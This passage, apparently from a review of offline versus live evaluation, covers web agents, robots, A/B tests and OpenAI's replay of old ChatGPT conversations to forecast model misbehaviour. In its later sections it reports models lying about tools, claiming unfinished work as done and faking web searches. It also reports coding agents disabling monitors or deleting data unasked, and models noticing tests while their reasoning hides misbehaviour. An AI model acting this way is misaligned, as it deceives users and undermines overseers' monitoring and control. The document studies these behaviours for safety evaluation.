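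A high correlation can also come from a cause that affects both scores. The eight planners differ in their neural networks, sensors and training data, and a larger network may raise both scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a small change that raises the NAVSIM score will also improve closed-loop driving. The relationship could also be stronger within one family of planners than across families. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family but not across families.

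The available results are also a selected sample, because researchers choose which benchmarks to report. Three of the five planners with the highest Bench2Drive scores among the original 15 had no matching NAVSIM score. A team whose offline benchmark failed to predict anything would have little reason to publish the comparison.

### Web agents that did better on live sites

Offline scores can greatly underestimate how well agents perform on live websites. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested four agents on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of recorded human demonstrations. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V to read screenshots and plan each step. In one version, a person carried out the clicks it described. In the offline test, agents had to match the recorded actions. In the online test, they worked on live websites, and a person judged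 whether they had completed the task.

| Agent | Offline, every step matched | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct with a person clicking | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* by Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) reports that SeeAct's success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% online. The original table gives the live result as 37.8%, and the offline figure of 12.2% allows one mistake. With no mistakes allowed, SeeAct completed three tasks offline and 34 live.

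Sager and colleagues call offline task success a lower bound on real success because the recording leaves out other valid solutions. The strict scores in the table fit that description. Scores that allow one wrong step aren't reliable estimates of live success either. They are too low by a factor of three for SeeAct and too high by a factor of almost three for FLAN-T5-XL.

The ranking also changed between offline and live tests. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on Mind2Web demonstrations, matched more individual steps than SeeAct on all three of the benchmark's full test sets. On live sites, it completed 8 tasks and SeeAct completed 34, a gap too large to explain by chance. FLAN-T5-XL also scored higher than GPT-4 offline and lower live, but that live gap was only four tasks. Training on demonstrations can raise agreement with the log much more than it raises live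 success.

These agents are old, and the live test did not exactly match the offline one. Zheng and colleagues updated tasks that depended on dates, replaced some that no longer worked, and left out those that required logging in. They also had a person watch for harmful actions, such as placing a real order.

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found smaller gaps on phones. They tested three agents on popular Chinese apps, first against recorded actions and then on real Android phones in a data centre.

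| Agent | Offline task success | Online task success |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three agents did better online, where they could recover from a wrong step, and their order stayed the same. With only three agents, that would happen by chance one time in six even if the offline and online rankings were unrelated. The increase of 4 to 10 points is also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues used only 86 of the 109 offline tasks in the online test because some apps had login problems. GPT-4o judged the online results and may have marked some failures as successes.

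Lenient judging can make live scores too high. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) tested agents on an offline version of WebVoyager, a web benchmark with 643 tasks. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower there than in the live results their developers had reported. The offline version checks which pages the agent visited and what it changed in the site's database, so an agent fails if it reports a booking it never submitted. The live results came from different teams, so differences in how they ran the tests may also explain part of the gap.

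The scoring rule can affect results as much as whether the test is live or offline. *WebCanvas* (2024) tests agents on live sites by checking whether they reach certain intermediate states, whatever actions they took. An agent that takes an unrecorded route can pass this check and fail Mind2Web's offline test. A tester would have to apply the same scoring rule in both settings to find out how much the live environment matters.

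### Step accuracy and finished computer tasks

AgentNetBench lists several acceptable actions for each step to try to account for tasks with more than one solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. In *OPENCUA*, they compared it with OSWorld-Verified, where agents use real desktop software and a program checks the outcome. Five models have published results on both benchmarks. The OSWorld-Verified results are for attempts of up to 15 steps.

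| Model | Correct steps on AgentNetBench | Completed tasks on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Offline and live scores are far apart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets two-thirds of its steps right offline but completes fewer than 5% of tasks live. The two scores rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but again the weak models account for much of that correlation. Among the three models that complete more than 5% of tasks, the correlation is 0.50.

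The offline and live rankings differ for only one pair of agents. OpenCUA-7B, from the benchmark's developers, beats OpenAI's agent offline, but OpenAI's agent scores higher on OSWorld with a limit of 15, 50 or 100 steps. The OpenCUA models were trained on demonstrations from the same collection as AgentNetBench, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this helps them offline. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's agent is much better at recognising when to stop, getting 80% of those decisions right compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B. Stopping accounts for only about 8% of the steps on AgentNetBench, so it has little effect on the average, but an agent that stops too early can fail the whole task.

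### Robots and matched simulation

For robots, a test seems to predict real success much better when it lets the policy act. In SIMPLER (2024), which tests robot policies in simulated scenes matched to real ones, success in simulation had a mean correlation of 0.92 with success on real robots, while the error in predicting recorded actions had a mean correlation of 0.31. If its physics is right, a simulation can show whether a small mistake makes the robot drop a cup or has no effect, which the error on recorded actions can't.

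A simulator can reach a correlation of 0.92 across policies without being able to predict individual attempts. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and another 90% of the time, both on a real robot and in simulation, but chance determines which attempts fail. The simulator then gets both success rates right and ranks the policies correctly, but a policy's failure in a simulated scene doesn't make it any more likely to fail in the same scene on the real robot.

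The correlation between individual attempts matters for SureSim (2025), a method that combines a few paired real trials with many simulated ones. The tester runs a policy on a real robot in a few scenes, simulates those same scenes, and then simulates many others. A simple version of the estimate is

$$\hat{S} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{X}_{\text{other}} - \bar{X}_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the real success rate, $\bar{X}_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulated success rate in the same scenes, and $\bar{X}_{\text{other}}$ is the simulated success rate in the other scenes. The tester sets $\lambda$ according to how closely real and simulated outcomes agree.

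Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 40 real trials. The simulator predicts 70% for those 40 scenes and 76% for 10,000 others, which suggests that the 40 scenes were harder than usual. With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding half of that six-point difference raises the estimate from 60% to 63%. If the simulator overstated both rates by ten points, the estimate would be the same, because the bias cancels in the subtraction.

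If simulated trials are plentiful and the tester uses the best value of $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $1-r^2$ times what it would be with the real trials alone, where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same scene. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number of real trials needed by 49%, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. In practice the savings are smaller, because the tester has to estimate $\lambda$ from a few real trials.

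Giving the simulator too much weight can make the estimate less precise. If real and simulated outcomes vary equally and the tester sets $\lambda$ to 1, the variance is $2(1-r)$ times that of the real trials alone. The tester then needs 40% fewer real trials than without the simulator if the correlation $r$ is 0.7, but 40% more if it is 0.3.

### Using offline estimates inside a live test

Offline methods can also make live tests more precise. In an A/B test, a website tries two policies on separate random groups of users and usually picks the one with the higher average reward. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) constructed such a test and repeated it 10,000 times with two fairly similar policies. Comparing the averages picked the worse policy 27.49% of the time, while importance weighting, using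 only a log from one of the policies, picked it 9.05% of the time.

The offline method made fewer wrong choices than the A/B test, even though its estimate of the other policy's value was noisier, because it scored both policies on the same records. The A/B test used two separate groups, so it did not gain from this pairing. Cases where the better policy's score was too low and the worse policy's was too high accounted for 20.26 of the A/B test's 27.49 percentage points of wrong choices, but only 3.39 of the offline method's 9.05.

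Konishi and colleagues bring this advantage into the A/B test by inventing a middle policy, M, and splitting the difference between policies A and B into two steps:

$$V(A) - V(B) = \big[V(A) - V(M)\big] + \big[V(M) - V(B)\big]$$

In a simple version, the tester estimates the first bracket by multiplying each reward in group A by $1 - \pi_M/\pi_A$, and the second by multiplying each reward in group B by $\pi_M/\pi_B - 1$. Each $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. If A and B are equally likely to recommend a certain video to a certain user, M can have the same probability, which makes both multipliers zero. Records of that recommendation then add no noise to the comparison, whereas a plain average includes their noise.

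In tests built from real video-recommendation logs, the full method made as few wrong choices as existing methods did with twice as much A/B data. It requires each policy's action probabilities, and the simple version works only if A and B both have some chance of taking each action that the middle policy, M, takes. If A always recommends one video to a user and B always recommends another, no middle policy can meet that condition.

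Konishi and colleagues took both their offline and A/B data from the same constructed environment rather than a live site, so users couldn't change their behaviour between the log and the test. The 9.05% error rate therefore shows how much pairing can reduce noise, but not that an old log would pick the better policy more often than a real A/B test.

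## Can replayed conversations predict how a language model behaves after release?

A chatbot is also a decision policy, with the conversation so far as its context and the next reply as its action. Whether a reply contains a threat or a made-up fact depends mostly on the reply itself, unlike whether the user comes back tomorrow, which depends on how they react to it. A developer can therefore check for such faults by having a new model write the next reply in an old conversation and grading that reply, without matching or weighting records.

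In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation. They used it at OpenAI to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with how often the models misbehaved with real users.

### From old conversations to a forecast

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
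2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each behaviour. The share of new replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies.

The grader was itself a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and judged only the last reply in each conversation.

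The data came from about 1.3 million de-identified conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work.

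The team compared replay with two other forecasting methods. The first used OpenAI's existing tests of each model on difficult prompts, which are real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts exist for nine of the 20 behaviours. To forecast the real failure rate from the rate on difficult prompts, the team fitted a straight line, on log scales, to the results of the three previous models. A line has two unknowns, so three points leave very little to check it with. The second method was the no-change forecast, in which the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the previous one.

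### How blind were the forecasts?

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it made the replay conditions more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results can't have influenced the new forecasts.

The team then found two mistakes in the rival forecasts. A programming error had made the difficult-prompt forecasts worse than they should have been. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had also been miscopied into the registration as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look bad. The table shows how many behaviours replay predicted better than each rival at each stage, with the p-value from a one-sided sign-flip test on the average loss.

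| Stage | Replay against no change | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, results still unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

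A bigger problem is that replay beat the difficult prompts mostly because those prompts gave such poor forecasts. According to the published losses, the no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rate, also beat them on those nine behaviours, by about 95% of replay's margin. For non-violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. Replay's forecast of 12.0 and the previous model's rate of 13.3 were both very close.

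### Getting the direction right

Before a release, a developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more common than about its exact rate. For the nine behaviours that difficult prompts cover, three successive releases give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. Across all the tracked behaviours, including those without difficult prompts, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size.

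Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on those prompts, so the prediction was no change each time, which counted as wrong. The replay predictions were right in all three cases, but they rested on little data. The extremism rates in replay were around one per 100,000, which is two or three flagged replies in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, 9 of 10 predictions are right for replay and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

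Only replay was right in five of the 13 cases, and there were no cases where only the difficult prompts were right, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 in a paired test. Even this p-value is too low, because the test treats repeated changes in the same behaviour as independent. On the 14 smaller changes, replay predicted the direction correctly for eight and the difficult prompts for nine.

A developer needs to know how often replay is right when it predicts a large change. This is more useful than the 12 of 13 figure because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Going by the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those, and in seven the real change was also at least 1.5-fold.

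### A correlation of 0.91 and a p-value of 0.66

Across 60 pairings of a behaviour with a release, the rates forecast from replayed conversations had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a log scale. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better on average than assuming that the rates would not change.

These results are compatible because some behaviours are far more common than others. Of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, 322 contained fabricated facts and only two contained a suspicion that the model was being tested. Any forecast that gets the rough frequency of each behaviour right will correlate well with the outcome, including one that repeats last month's rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the forecast of no change.

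A harder test is to correlate the predicted and actual changes, calculated by dividing each forecast and each actual rate by GPT-5.2's rate. This correlation is only about 0.4, again on a log scale, but rises to about 0.7 when one behaviour, calculator hacking, is left out. Both figures are slightly inflated because any error in GPT-5.2's measured rate affects both the predicted and actual changes. Replay therefore contains some information about what will change, but the 0.91 mostly measures something other than change.

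The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, the loss is

$$L(p) = -\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

For a rare behaviour with true rate $\theta$, forecasting $p$ instead of $\theta$ adds about $\theta \ln(\theta/p) - \theta + p$ to the loss. For a given ratio of $\theta$ to $p$, this grows in proportion to $\theta$. Forecasting half the true rate therefore adds 100 times as much loss for a behaviour at 300 per 100,000 as for one at 3 per 100,000, and a few common behaviours can determine the result of the whole test. The table below lists the seven behaviours that affected the result most or whose rates changed in instructive ways. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means that replay did worse than a forecast of no change.

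| Behaviour | Actual rate | Replay | No change | Extra loss from replay (× 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
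| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| All 20 behaviours | | | | +64.6 |

Replay would have come out ahead if the comparison had left out fabricated facts, and much further behind if it had left out lying about tools, where replay correctly predicted a threefold rise. Because the result depends on so few behaviours, a p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the two forecasts are equally good.

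### Why replay did better where rates moved

Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

Replay's eight wins out of 11 are less impressive than they look, because some of the pattern follows from simple arithmetic. The no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of two when a rate doubles, but it is almost perfect when a rate stays the same, and replay can then only lose by whatever error its own method adds. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives replay's median error as 1.5-fold. A method with that error will usually win where rates at least double and lose where they hardly move.

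Williams and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a fixed bias in their replay. For harassment, replay estimated a rate of 36.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 63.4, and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0. Both estimates are too low, but comparing them suggests that little would change, which is nearly correct.

That suggests a better forecast, which multiplies the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two replayed rates. For the nine disallowed-content behaviours with the necessary figures, its typical error (a geometric mean) would have been about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for plain replay and 1.6-fold for assuming no change. These errors were calculated after the fact on nine behaviours, so the forecast needs testing on another release.

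### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Replay predicted a sharp fall when the rate actually rose, while the no-change forecast was off by a factor of three.

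To find out why forecasts failed, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it had some. Write $r(5.4)$ for the real rate and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations recorded with GPT-5.2. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The ratio $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ shows the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. The ratio $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so any difference from 1 beyond sampling noise comes from differences between replay conditions and the real service. The two effects can cancel, for instance if poor replay conditions halve a rate and using old conversations doubles it.

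Poor replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect conditions, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The replay conditions therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the estimate for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a problem it has since fixed. Behaviour that involves a browser tool seems especially likely to depend on such details.

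This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software but can't record next month's conversations. The developer can also check for this kind of error before release by replaying the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with the model's real rates. The check may miss a problem that affects only the new model.

Changes in traffic still matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

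### One reply, one grader and rare failures

Replay tests a single reply in a conversation that another model helped write, so it leaves out how the new model's own earlier replies would have changed what the user asked. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. People may also bring new kinds of requests to a more capable model, which old conversations can't contain.

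All the reported rates depend on an automated grader. The same grader scores the replayed and real replies, so some of its mistakes affect both rates equally. If it misses half of all lies in each set, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate. Comparing forecasts with real traffic therefore tests only how well they predict what the grader will flag. Finding out whether the grader is right requires human review or some other independent check.

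For most of the misaligned behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to tell honest mistakes from deliberate misbehaviour. That evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, found that Astra's reasoning revealed its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did.

Replays can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. According to OpenAI, these experiments can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example. A developer could replay more of the risky-looking conversations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, but that won't help if no old conversation would trigger the failure.

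The team also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, the 700,000 real conversations would contain about 20 examples on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. An automated search found nothing new. The conclusion that the prediction held assumes that the search finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is one success, when the search found calculator hacking in replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have caught the habit before release. Replay could therefore reveal the habit in one model and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it would be in a later one.

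One reason to accept these limits is that models behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. When asked to tell real conversations from tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from each group of conventional tests.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to replay, because an agent might read a file, run a program and contact a server hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't easily restore those systems to their earlier state, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

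Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and found that the imitation improved greatly when the simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that a repeated command can get the same answer, including any failure of the tool
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands
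- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds of help, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. A better judge might still notice differences. A more reassuring result is that replaying GPT-5.4 with simulated tools produced roughly the same rates of misbehaviour as its real work, though OpenAI describes the rates as only "just about" within the error bars.

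OpenAI later used this method on GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 even if no task led to a flag for both models.

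Realism was lower this time, with the judge choosing the simulated version in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Such awareness may make a model behave better than usual, which would make the forecast too optimistic. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but a model could have been aware of the test without writing it down.

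### Can outsiders do it with public conversations?

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, modestly better than chance.

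*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones but can't predict a modest change in one behaviour. WildChat messages also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though people wrote them before the behaviour existed.

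It did much worse on six behaviours that have more to do with agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. Since an error factor can't be less than 1, the two figures must come from different kinds of average, and a few enormous misses probably account for the 37. Large misses are unsurprising with this material, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

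Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both. But both rankings come from offline tests, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts behaviour after release. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely be measuring ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to provoke.

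### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used replay to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared one replayed rate with another, which removes the kind of bias that distorted the harassment forecast. It predicted that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same, but that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these two changes were significant, at a lenient cut-off of 0.1 and without correction for multiple tests. If none of the ten behaviours had really changed, that cut-off would still produce about one false alarm on average.

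The replay conditions seem to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, and most of the larger errors were for rare behaviours, where chance could explain them. This error reflects only how faithful the replay was, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 1.5-fold error, which also included the effect of changing traffic.

OpenAI had also published replay estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but it couldn't test them in the July card because it had since changed its replay software so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. It promised to prioritize such checks for future models, which would mean keeping the graders and the sampling method fixed until behavior after release has been measured.
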